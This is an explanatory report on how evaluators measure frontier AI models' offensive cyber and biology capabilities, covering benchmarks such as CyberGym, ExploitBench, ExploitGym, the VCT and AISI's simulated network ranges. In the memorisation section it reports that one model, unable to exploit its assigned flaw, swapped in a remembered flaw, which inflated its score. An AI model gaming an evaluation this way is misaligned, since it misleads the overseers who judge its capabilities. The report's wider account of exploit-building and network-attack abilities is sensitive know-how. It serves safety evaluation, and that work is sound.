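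Other groups have found broadly similar rates. Peters (2025), in *Extending cyber task horizons*, reports a doubling time of about five months across five sets of security tasks. A Lyptus Research study with ten security professionals, described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, compared with 9.8 months since 2019. AISI calculates 4.2 months for METR's software tasks.

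The horizons themselves agree much less. In June 2025 Peters put the best models' 50 per cent horizon at six minutes, while AISI's figure for the middle of that year was over an hour. The two used different tasks, and Peters gave each model only one attempt. Growth rates can still agree because a constant proportional error cancels out. If an evaluator's human times are all double what they should be, every model's horizon doubles too, but the time between doublings stays the same.

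An error that grows with task length doesn't cancel out, and AISI has the least evidence for long tasks. The institute timed people on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. The newest models' horizons depend heavily on the only six tasks that take eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on those. The trend is also based on few models. To check whether any single model was responsible for it, AISI left out each one in turn, and the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

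The token budget makes a bigger difference. AISI capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens to compare new models with old ones, and because without the cap the newest models succeeded so often that it could not calculate a horizon. Tasks that take people longer generally take models more tokens, so the cap is most likely to cut off attempts at the longest tasks. The evaluator records these attempts as failures, even though the model might have succeeded with more tokens. The link between human time and token use is loose, since Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks under the cap.

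McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how the number of tokens used affects results on 71 capture-the-flag tasks. Each of ten models had five attempts at each task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The researchers plotted the share of tasks solved against tokens used, and none of the ten curves was nearly flat at 50 million tokens, which they defined as rising by less than one percentage point for every tenfold increase in tokens. Newer models solved more tasks, more consistently and with fewer tokens.

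Raising the cap therefore helps new models more than old ones, which makes progress look faster. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published around the start of July 2026, found that the trend for models released over the previous year was about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If a horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a trend 60 per cent steeper would double it about every 2.9 months, or roughly seventeenfold in a year. The best models' 80 per cent horizon rose from about 2 hours at the lower budget to about 14 hours at the higher one. The longest task in the suite in May was 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation beyond any task the models attempted. AISI had published no newer horizon estimate by late November.

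The same token cap doesn't guarantee an equal comparison, because the scaffold affects how much a model can do with its tokens. In 2025 AISI spent two weeks improving a model's scaffold, and the new version reached the same 25 per cent success rate with 13 per cent of the tokens. At that success rate, the old scaffold would have needed more than seven times as many tokens to match the new one under a cap of 2.5 million.

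There is no single correct budget. McFadyen and colleagues argue that large budgets indicate what well-funded attackers could achieve, and small ones what everyone else could. More people will also be able to afford large budgets as token prices fall. A doubling time is best read as specific to a particular suite and budget. Even so, every estimate since 2024 is well under a year, and the known bias from the cap makes progress look slower than it is.

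### Questions for biologists

Biology tests use the same design, but fewer of the answers are short strings that a program can check. Some tests require only recalling facts, while others require planning a whole experiment, and a model can do well on the first kind and badly on the second. Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite scored 82 per cent on 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. It scored 49 per cent on ProtocolQA, where each of 108 questions contains a laboratory procedure with one mistake to correct, and 24 per cent on BioLP-bench, which requires longer answers about real procedures. The scores are not directly comparable, partly because guessing helps more with multiple choice, but a developer who reported only the first score would give a misleading picture of the model's practical knowledge.

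The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), developed by SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, focuses on practical knowledge. Its questions, many of which include images, describe problems with laboratory procedures that virologists usually learn to fix through experience. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent, even with internet access.

The format is probably part of the reason experts scored so low. According to SecureBio, a multiple-response question requires the model to select all the correct answers. Suppose each question has five statements to judge independently, and a reply counts only if all five judgements are right. A virologist who is right about each statement three times in four would get only 0.75⁵, or about 24 per cent, of the questions right, while a model that is right nine times in ten would get 59 per cent. Under this rule, a fairly modest advantage on each statement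 becomes a very large one in the final score.

Models passed the experts some time ago. Nova 2.0 Lite scored 29 per cent, and Amazon still judged it far enough below the danger level to release. In September 2026 Anthropic reported 58 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1, 59 for Mythos 5 and 55 for Claude Opus 5. Before a recent update to Anthropic's test software, Opus 5 had scored 59 and Mythos 5 had scored 56, so the order of those two models depended on the software. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful. The VCT therefore no longer distinguishes these models, even though they still get about four questions in ten wrong. Anthropic treats the experts' average as the threshold for a notable result, so a score more than twice as high gives the company little new information.

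Refusals make the scores harder to interpret. A pre-release model that SecureBio tested in August 2026 beat every other model the group had tried on the VCT. On two other biology tests, only Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 did better after SecureBio corrected for refusals, and those two had refused between 35 and 90 per cent of the questions. Counting refusals as wrong answers understates a model's ability, but excluding them bases the score only on the questions it answered, which may be easier or harder than the rest.

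AISI wrote private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each in biology and chemistry. They cover experiment design, laboratory techniques and the output of scientific software. For the human baseline, people with PhDs in relevant subjects or equivalent professional experience scored 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry. Models first passed the biology baseline at the start of 2024. By late 2025 the best models scored 60 per cent higher than that baseline, or about 61 per cent.

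The margin was larger in troubleshooting, which means working out from a description why an experiment went wrong. Experts scored 44 per cent on the biology questions. The first model overtook them in mid-2024, and by the end of 2025 every leading model that AISI tested had done so, with the best scoring almost 90 per cent higher than the experts. This may be the more worrying result when it comes to people without training, because they can find a procedure in a textbook but not the reason it failed this time.

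AISI also had models write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. A protocol can be written in many acceptable ways, so no answer key can list them all. Instead, language models score each protocol from 1 to 10. A score below 5 means that something essential is missing and the experiment could not work. Models began to produce feasible protocols in late 2024. AISI then had some of the protocols tried in a laboratory to check that the scores were valid.

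The institute also asked people without a scientific background to write a virology protocol, some with a model's help and others with only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher with the model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, so if one person in five had succeeded with the internet alone, slightly more than half would have succeeded with the model.

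Without a laboratory check, a marking scheme for long answers can fail correct answers and pass wrong ones. Anthropic plans to retire an automated test of DNA design because its scoring may reject approaches that would work and accept designs that would not. In software testing terms, the test's oracle may be neither complete nor sound. Mythos 5.1 scored 81 and 87 per cent on two long written tasks in virology, just over Anthropic's threshold of 80, but the company still finds that the model makes mistakes that take significant expertise to catch.

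Extra tokens and attempts may help less with written questions than with capture-the-flag tasks, because a model can test an exploit but usually can't test an answer about biology. McFadyen and colleagues found a similar pattern on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, though they did not use biology tests. Repeated attempts added 25 percentage points to the models' scores when the models received automatic feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they did not. A novice with a laboratory question usually doesn't have such feedback.

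Some of AISI's newer questions are closer to laboratory work because they include photographs, such as of colonies in a dish or the reading on an instrument. Models surpassed the experts on these in mid-2025. But the person who wrote the question had already noticed the problem, photographed it clearly and described it. A novice has to do all of that before a model can help, and then carry out the advice by hand.

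## Tests on real software, with known and unknown flaws

Browsers, databases and operating systems, unlike capture-the-flag tasks, contain flaws that nobody planted, often deep in millions of lines of working code. Evaluators can give a model an old version of this software with a flaw that has since been reported and fixed, which provides an answer to check against, or they can give it the current version and see whether it finds new flaws.

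### Finding a flaw and building an exploit for it

A program that opens image files might use the length given at the top of each file without checking it. If that length is false, the program writes past the memory reserved for the image and crashes. Somebody who notices the mistake and makes a file that triggers it has found a vulnerability, but so far can only crash the program. To build an exploit, they must turn the stray write into something more useful to an attacker, usually code execution, which is the ability to run their own commands on the machine. They must also get past defences that the software's makers added because they expected such mistakes.

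Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that an attacker needs to be able to both find flaws and exploit them. Defenders can do a lot by finding flaws alone, because they can repair a flaw without knowing whether anyone could have exploited it. Many tests begin partway between finding and exploiting, with reproduction, where the model has to trigger a flaw that someone else has found and described.

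A model can be much better at triggering flaws than at exploiting them. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), the model reproduced 1,724 known flaws in Linux and built working exploits for 948 of them, or 55 per cent. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had built working exploits for only 166 with the same tools.

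### Four tests built from known flaws

Public databases describe thousands of repaired flaws, and researchers have turned some of them into tests. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) uses flaws in web applications. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses memory errors in open-source programs, most of them found by Google's fuzzing service. Two tests of exploit-building followed in May 2026. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers ordinary programs, the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and V8, the engine that runs the code of web pages in Chrome. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) concentrates on V8.

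| Test | Flaws | What the model receives | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 1,507 | The code before the repair, a working copy of the program and a short description of the flaw | An input that crashes the old version but not the repaired one |
| CVE-Bench | 40 | A running web application and eight possible attack goals, with or without a description of the flaw | Achieving any one of the goals |
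| ExploitBench | 41 | The code, a description of the flaw and the repair, with the normal defences on | Up to 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to code execution |
| ExploitGym | 898 | The code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw, with the defences usually off | Code execution by means of that flaw |

CyberGym measures whether a model can reproduce a known flaw from a written description. The median description is 24 words long and the median program has 387,491 lines, so the model still has to work out what input would make the program reach the faulty code. Wang and colleagues test each input on the program before and after the repair, with extra checks that stop the program if it misuses memory. If only the old version crashes, the input has triggered the flaw that the repair removed.

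Human experts need about five hours to reproduce a flaw from a public report. The best result in 2025 was by GPT-5, which reproduced 22 per cent of a sample of 300 flaws. By June 2026 GPT-5.5-Cyber had reached 85.6 per cent and Claude Mythos 5 had reached 83.8 per cent, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. Epoch AI considers the test essentially saturated, partly because about 5 per cent of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw. But a high score doesn't show that a model can find flaws without a description. When Wang and colleagues withheld the descriptions in 2025, the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell from about 9 per cent to 3.5 per cent.

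CVE-Bench can test whether a model can both find and exploit a flaw. Its flaws all have a severity score of at least 9 out of 10, and the attack goals include logging in as the administrator, reading a secret database table and making the site unresponsive. A grading program on the same server checks whether the model has achieved one of these goals. In the "one-day" setting, the model also gets the published description of the flaw, while in the "zero-day" setting it has to find the flaw without it. The flaw is public in both settings, so "zero-day" means only that the evaluators withhold the description.

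In March 2025, the best system Zhu and colleagues tested succeeded on 13 per cent of the tasks with the description and 10 per cent without it. Eleven months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 per cent, according to *CyberEvolver* (2026). OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 tasks and gave the model neither a description nor the source code. It used the original version of the test, without other researchers' corrections to faults in the grading, but such faults are unlikely to explain a ninefold rise. In September 2026, OpenAI retired the test as saturated.

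### Partial credit and full exploits

A pass-or-fail test gives the same zero to a model that never reached the faulty code and one that nearly took over the machine. Lee and Brumley therefore divided the work into 16 steps. Two are for reaching the faulty code and three for triggering the flaw. Four are for controlling memory inside V8's sandbox, a walled-off area meant to contain damage, and five for accessing memory outside it. The last two are for taking control of the program and code execution.

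A grading program checks each step without relying on a person or another model. For example, to test whether a model has gained the ability to read memory, the program hides a new random number there each time and checks whether the model's code returns it, so the model can't pass by guessing or by claiming success. Each attempt ends after 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking and one use of a tool.

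In May 2026, this design showed a sharp boundary between causing a crash and executing code. Eight publicly available models reached the faulty code on nearly every flaw and often produced a crash, but only GPT-5.5 executed code, on one flaw and only with OpenAI's own scaffold. The restricted Claude Mythos Preview did so on 18 of the 41 flaws. Four months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave scores of 100 per cent for Astra, 78.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70 for Claude Opus 5. Scores below 100 include partial credit, so Sol's result does not mean it fully exploited 78.5 per cent of the flaws. OpenAI also combines the steps a model achieves over five attempts.

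ExploitGym gives no partial credit. The model must retrieve a string that only someone with code execution could read, and another AI model then examines the record to judge whether the first model used the intended flaw. Wang and colleagues compared the verdicts of two AI judges with those of human experts on 58 cases. One judge agreed with the experts on all 58 and the other on 56.

With two hours per task and most of the defences off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 120. When the researchers repeated the solved tasks with standard defences on, the successes fell to 45 and 21, respectively. Defences that predate AI attackers still stopped most of the exploits, although the models had only one attempt at each task.

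The time limit reduced Mythos Preview's number of successes. When the researchers allowed six hours, it was still gaining successes at the end, while Claude Opus 4.6 had stopped improving after about half an hour. The later Opus 4.7 had only 7 successes to Opus 4.6's 15, because it often classed a flaw as unexploitable early on and gave up. This may reflect a lack of persistence more than a lack of skill, and better elicitation might have made it persist longer.

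Astra later scored 42.4 per cent and Sol 30.3 per cent when OpenAI ran both without a time limit. Bot Mutiny reports 48.5 per cent for GPT-6 Cyber and 32.1 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. Comparisons across announcements are less reliable. Neowin reported 25.95 per cent for GPT-5.5, about twice its rate in the original experiment, and 39.5 per cent for GPT-5.5-Cyber, higher than the later figure for GPT-5.6 Cyber. OpenAI had meanwhile adopted a version of the test with 869 tasks that keeps models offline, so the change of test may explain some of the apparent decline.

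### The ceiling on an ExploitGym score

Zhu and colleagues exploited every flaw in CVE-Bench before testing any models, which took 5 to 24 hours of work per flaw. They therefore know that every task can be solved. Nobody has done this for all of ExploitGym, and some of its flaws may let an attacker crash the program but never control it.

The ExploitGym researchers told Epoch AI privately that they thought 60 to 70 per cent of the flaws allowed code execution with the defences off. At 65 per cent, about 584 of the 898 tasks would be solvable. A model that built 300 exploits would have solved 33 per cent of all tasks but 51 per cent of the solvable ones.

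If the newer version of the test has the same share of solvable tasks, about 65 per cent, then GPT-6 Cyber's score of 48.5 per cent means it solved about 75 per cent of them. It failed 51.5 per cent of all tasks, and about two-thirds of those failures (35 percentage points) would be on tasks that no model could solve, so they would not be evidence about its ability. A later model might also stop improving at around 65 per cent because the remaining tasks are unsolvable, and this could be mistaken for a limit of the model.

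The correction leaves the ratio between two models' scores unchanged, so Astra still solved 1.4 times as many tasks as Sol. The correction matters most for estimating how much room for improvement remains. The 65 per cent figure is an expert guess, and only a working exploit can prove that a task is solvable.

### Working out an answer or remembering it

All four tests use published flaws, so the worry Anthropic's team had about old Firefox flaws applies here too. A model's training data may include a flaw's description, its fix or even a full exploit, and this material can raise the model's score without improving its performance on unreported flaws.

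Wang and colleagues looked for this effect in CyberGym by comparing flaws disclosed before and after each model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 11.9 per cent of the earlier flaws and 12.5 per cent of the later ones, so it showed no sign of memorisation. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 9.7 to 5.6 per cent. This drop was not statistically significant, but the later group contained only 142 flaws, of which GPT-4.1 reproduced eight. A test this small could easily miss a moderate effect, and it is weak evidence about models released since.

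A model can also cheat by using a different flaw that it remembers. An old version of a program contains the flaw that the evaluator chose and most of those that people discovered in it later. In one ExploitBench task, OpenAI gave Astra the description and repair of a flaw from 2023. Astra couldn't build an exploit for it, so it recalled a flaw from 2024 and used that instead. OpenAI warned that exposure to old flaws might have inflated Astra's perfect score.

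ExploitGym uses a judge partly to exclude such cases. GPT-5.5 retrieved the secret string in 210 tasks but used the intended flaw in only 120, while Mythos Preview retrieved it in 226 and used the intended flaw in 157. Memory does not explain all of the difference. The models often came across a nearby flaw that was easier to exploit, and sometimes searched the code for a new one after deciding that the original was no use. Counting only exploits of the intended flaw suits a software maker who wants to know how serious that flaw is. For an evaluator worried about attackers, it leaves out successes that an attacker could use.

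To address the worry about memorisation, OpenAI built a new version of ExploitBench from 20 severe V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 39.0 per cent and Sol 5.5 per cent. The 300-turn limit had cut off some of Sol's attempts, and Sol scored 11.5 per cent when fewer were cut off. Astra's score was therefore about three to seven times Sol's, depending on the limit.

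A model can't remember an exploit for a flaw that was disclosed after its training data ended, so the 39 per cent is good evidence of skill. During the test Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. But the drop from 100 to 39 per cent does not measure how much memory helped on the older set, because the new test requires code execution and covers official Chrome releases, while the old one gives partial credit. Some of the 20 flaws may also be impossible to exploit under the test's conditions. To isolate the effect of memory, OpenAI would have to score old and new flaws of similar difficulty in the same way.

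Another OpenAI test avoids public answers by using flaws that are all zero-days except one. It gives a model 22 pieces of software, including programs that read files and filters that control network traffic. Astra succeeded on ten of the 22 and Sol on one. These tests go out of date too, because the flaws have to be disclosed so that the software's makers can repair them, and later models may then read the disclosures.

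### Confirming a flaw when there is no answer key

CyberGym accidentally showed how to check for unknown flaws. The models sometimes produced inputs that crashed both the old and repaired versions of a program. These inputs failed the test because they had not triggered the intended flaw, but something else was still making the repaired program crash.

Wang and colleagues collected 759 of these crashes and ran the inputs on the latest version of each program. Only 35 still caused a crash. The researchers traced the causes by hand and grouped the crashes that came from the same mistake, which left nine distinct flaws that nobody had reported. On average, these had been in the software for at least 969 days. In a separate experiment, the researchers had models search 431 projects with no description to guide them. GPT-5 produced 56 crashes, which the same kind of checking reduced to 22 new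 flaws.

Many flaws never cause a crash. For example, a flaw may let an app delete messages that it only has permission to read. In such cases, the evaluator can set a goal that an attacker should not be able to achieve and check whether the model achieves it. A working exploit proves that the flaw exists. The software's maintainers provide a further check when they confirm the report and fix the flaw.

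These methods can confirm that a reported flaw is real, but they can't show which flaws the model missed. Nobody knows how many flaws the 431 projects contained, so the count of 22 can't be turned into a success rate. The evaluator can still compare two models on the same code if both have similar tools and budgets.

### From Big Sleep to Mythos Preview

In November 2024, Google's Project Zero reported in *From Naptime to Big Sleep* that an AI agent had found a memory error in SQLite, a widely used database program. Project Zero had developed the agent, called Big Sleep, with Google DeepMind. The agent started from recent changes to the code and looked for related mistakes. SQLite's developers fixed the error the day they received the report, before it appeared in an official release. The Google team called this the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory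 flaw in widely used software. A single find doesn't establish how often an agent would find such flaws.

The AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, planted flaws in real open-source programs so that the share found could be measured. In the final in August 2025, seven teams' systems found 54 planted flaws, more than three-quarters of the total, and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. The teams combined language models with fuzzing and other conventional tools, so the results do not separate the models' contribution from that of the other tools. Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

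Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (April 2026) describes flaws the model found in some of the most closely examined software in the world. One was a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system known for its security that let an attacker crash a machine over the network. Anthropic also had experts review 198 of the model's reports by hand, and they agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 per cent of cases. This check matters because maintainers have limited time, and many wrong or exaggerated reports could do them more harm than good.

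The same account compares several models on about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs. Anthropic sorted the results into five levels, from a simple crash to complete control of the program. Claude Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, each reached the lowest level 150 to 175 times and the next about 100 times, but reached the third only once. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at the two lowest levels and took complete control of ten fully patched programs. The increase in crashes was substantial, but the new ability to take complete control was a bigger change.

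Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported a different kind of flaw, in a digital signature scheme called HAWK. Digital signatures prove who sent a message. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles an attacker's work, so reducing 128 bits to 64 would make an attack 2⁶⁴ times easier.

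The weakness was in HAWK's mathematics, so no crash could have revealed it, and experts could check the attack by following the argument. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no systems needed repair, and cryptographers learned of the weakness before the scheme could become part of a standard. The result shows what a model and a specialist can achieve together, but not how much either could have done alone.

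### FrontierCyber

Irregular, the security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, has a standing test that can require a model to find unknown flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes this test, FrontierCyber, which uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Irregular gives the model a goal and can verify whether the model has reached it, but plants no flaw and prepares no route to the goal. Some challenges require the model to find a new flaw, while others can be solved by exploiting a known one in a realistic set-up.

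Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, and Sol solved 34. Irregular had sorted the challenges in advance by how hard it expected them to be.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and Sol did slightly worse on the easy ones than on either. The predicted difficulty evidently did not match what the models found difficult. The score of zero on the elite challenges is consistent with Irregular's finding that Astra made no successful attack on a fully hardened target. But there were only seven elite challenges, and a model that can solve a third of such challenges would still fail all seven about one time in seventeen. Some may also have no solution, since nobody planted one.

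The successes are easier to interpret. Astra found a memory error in a widely used database that let an attacker on the network run commands on the server. It also used a memory error in a browser's engine to run code, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox. An attacker would need a second flaw to take over an ordinary browser. On an up-to-date phone, Astra found a way for an app that could only read text messages to change or delete them.

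A security company paid to find bugs could have given a model the same software, confirmed the flaws in the same way and sent the same reports to the makers, as Irregular is doing. The makers of the database have one memory error to repair, and Astra's 140 failures on other challenges don't matter to them. Irregular needs those failures to compare Astra with Sol. It concluded that malicious use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

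### How much better was Mythos Preview?

Individual tests become saturated or their rules change, which makes progress hard to track. Epoch AI combined about fifteen of them, including the four described above and AISI's capture-the-flag suites, into a single index of cyber ability. The best models' scores had risen roughly in a straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (90 per cent confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

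Some commentators had argued that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equally good. Epoch AI attributes part of the disagreement to some testers having used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. On several of the tests, models were also already scoring near the maximum, and the gap became visible only on newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

Most of the tests in the index measure exploit-building, and Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly a big advance in that ability. Its advantage in finding flaws is less certain. When Epoch AI published its analysis in June 2026, it knew of no unsaturated public test of finding flaws in source code. Companies reported many more flaws after Anthropic gave them access to the model, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search. Earlier models might have found many of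 the same flaws if someone had spent as much running them. The start-up AISLE says even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

Better exploit-building can still make the search for flaws more useful. A model shows that a suspected flaw is real by exploiting it, and Epoch AI thinks this partly explains why Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than earlier models. It was also better at judging which flaws were serious. Both improvements save time for the people who read the reports.

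Newer tests may help to separate finding flaws from exploiting them. SEC-bench Pro contains 183 flaws in the browser engines of Chrome and Firefox, and the model has to find a flaw and trigger it. Astra scored 85.4 per cent and Sol 79.1, a much smaller gap than on the tests of exploit-building, although scores this high leave less room for a gap. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) contains 920 flaws, and the model has to find the flaw, trigger it and write the repair. This covers the whole of a defender's job, and could show whether models are getting better at repairing software as quickly as at attacking it.

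An evaluator needs to know whether the rise in reported flaws comes from a better model or a bigger budget. If spending explains most of the rise, attackers with enough money could have found many of these flaws with older models, and restricting access to the newest model would offer less protection than it seems to.

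## Simulated company networks

Most of the tests on real software end once a model has exploited a flaw. In an attack on a company, that may be only the first step, because the data or machinery the attacker wants is usually somewhere else in the network. To test the rest of the attack, evaluators use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model starts with limited access and has to reach a goal elsewhere in the network. Much of the public evidence comes from ranges that AISI built.

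### Chaining many steps together

In a capture-the-flag task, the model is given a small system that is known to contain a weakness. In a range, it may have to choose which of twenty machines to investigate. Even a model with every separate skill could lose track of the task, because it has to use what it learned on one machine on another hours later, and recognize when an approach is failing and try something else.

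Small weaknesses also add up over a long attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at each. If any failure ends the attempt, the model's chance of completing the attack is 0.95³², or about 19 per cent. If the model can notice a failure and retry the step once, its chance of success rises to 99.75 per cent on each step and about 92 per cent for the whole attack. Real steps differ in difficulty and some mistakes are irreversible, but a model that recovers well can outperform one that is slightly more skilled at every step.

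Each of Irregular's Atomic Challenges tests one skill, while its CyScenarioBench consists of ten long attack tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved nine of the ten at least once.

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single skills: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Single skills: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Single skills: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| Long attacks (CyScenarioBench) | 27% | 59% |

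Sol scored close to the maximum on two of the three single skills but failed about three-quarters of its attempts at the long attacks. Astra's average on the long attacks was more than double Sol's. The single-skill challenges are not the separate parts of the long attacks and may be easier, so the table can't show how many of Sol's failures came from having to chain steps. But an evaluator who had run only the first two tests would have seen little room for Sol's successor to improve.

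### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's first range, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The model has to extract data from a protected internal database. AISI built in weaknesses that form a 32-step path to this data, and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The second range, Cooling Tower, has seven steps and simulates an industrial control system, the computers that run physical equipment.

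AISI counts how many steps the model completes in each attempt and how many attempts reach the end. In their study of token budgets, McFadyen and colleagues used results from The Last Ones and scored progress by nine milestones, each covering several steps. Partial scores are useful here, as in ExploitBench, because for a long time no model reached the end.

In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. Someone who looked only at the averages might conclude that the new model was moderately better, and miss that it could sometimes take over the whole network, which Opus 4.6 had never done.

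Step counts can also understate a model's abilities, because the steps come in order and one obstacle can keep the model from attempting the rest. In April, Mythos Preview failed to finish Cooling Tower because it got stuck on sections of the range with ordinary computers. AISI therefore warned against taking the result as a sign that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

A month later, AISI tested a newer version of the same model and said it was the first model to complete both ranges (quoted in Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

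| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 or 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

gentic.news reports that GPT-5.5 completed two of ten attempts, while a later article, *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, reports three. The difference hardly matters, since ten attempts are too few to distinguish models with such similar results. Mythos Preview's rise from three completions to six between versions could also be luck. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would get at least six of their nine combined successes about 18 per cent of the time. The newer version's completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence that it had improved, because no model had finished that network before.

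The two versions had the same name, which fits Epoch AI's explanation for the dispute over whether Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5. An April evaluation of "Mythos Preview" would have been out of date by mid-May, so a report on a model should identify the exact version evaluated.

### What a larger token budget adds

AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at a range, forty times the cap it used to compare models on short tasks. In AISI's 2026 paper on the two ranges, Folkerts and colleagues compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent. With a gain of that size, a model that had completed ten steps of The Last Ones would complete about sixteen.

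An attacker needs no extra skill to use a bigger token budget, only a small amount of money. AISI reported that a run of 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85 at list prices. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the 100-million-token limit, and AISI expected it to get further with a larger budget.

Extra tokens help stronger models more than weaker ones. The Decoder describes AISI's graph of progress on The Last Ones, in which the curve for GPT-4o flattens early while the curves for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber climb steeply beyond a million tokens. A weak model that stops making progress spends the rest of its budget repeating itself or pursuing dead ends. A low budget therefore understates the newest models' lead over their predecessors, as it does on the short tasks.

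There is less evidence at higher token budgets. AISI did not run GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 3.7 past 10 million tokens. Three other models, including Opus 4.5, had fifteen runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million, so one lucky run could noticeably raise their averages above 10 million.

### Zero Energy

When AISI published its first results for Mythos Preview, it expected that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish the best models from one another. It then designed several more difficult ranges with advice from the NCSC (National Cyber Security Centre), the British government's authority on computer security. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI described it on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*.

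Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research sections. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists some of the network's protections, including single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and security software on the machines. The American security company SpecterOps helped build the network, and the NCSC helped review its design.

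The model starts with access to the network but no account on the company's systems. AISI tells it to gain administrative control of the research section, without advising it how. The model must recover a particular secret belonging to that section's administrator to prove it has succeeded.

AISI tested three OpenAI models:

| Model | Runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
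| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Counting that run as a failure would change little.

The newer model took a little over a third of the time at about 40 per cent of the cost. Both models succeeded every time they finished, so a count of successes could not have shown this improvement. Time and cost therefore become more useful measures as a range approaches saturation. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) gives the fastest run as 5 hours and 18 minutes, at an estimated $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a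 lot longer".

The models also worked in ways AISI had never seen in its ranges. AISI says they formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and combined what they learned on different systems. When they lacked a suitable tool, they built one or repaired one they had. This behaviour may be more informative for a capability evaluation than the success rate, because a model that can do research on an unfamiliar system is likely to be useful on others too.

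### Why an unplanted route makes success more informative

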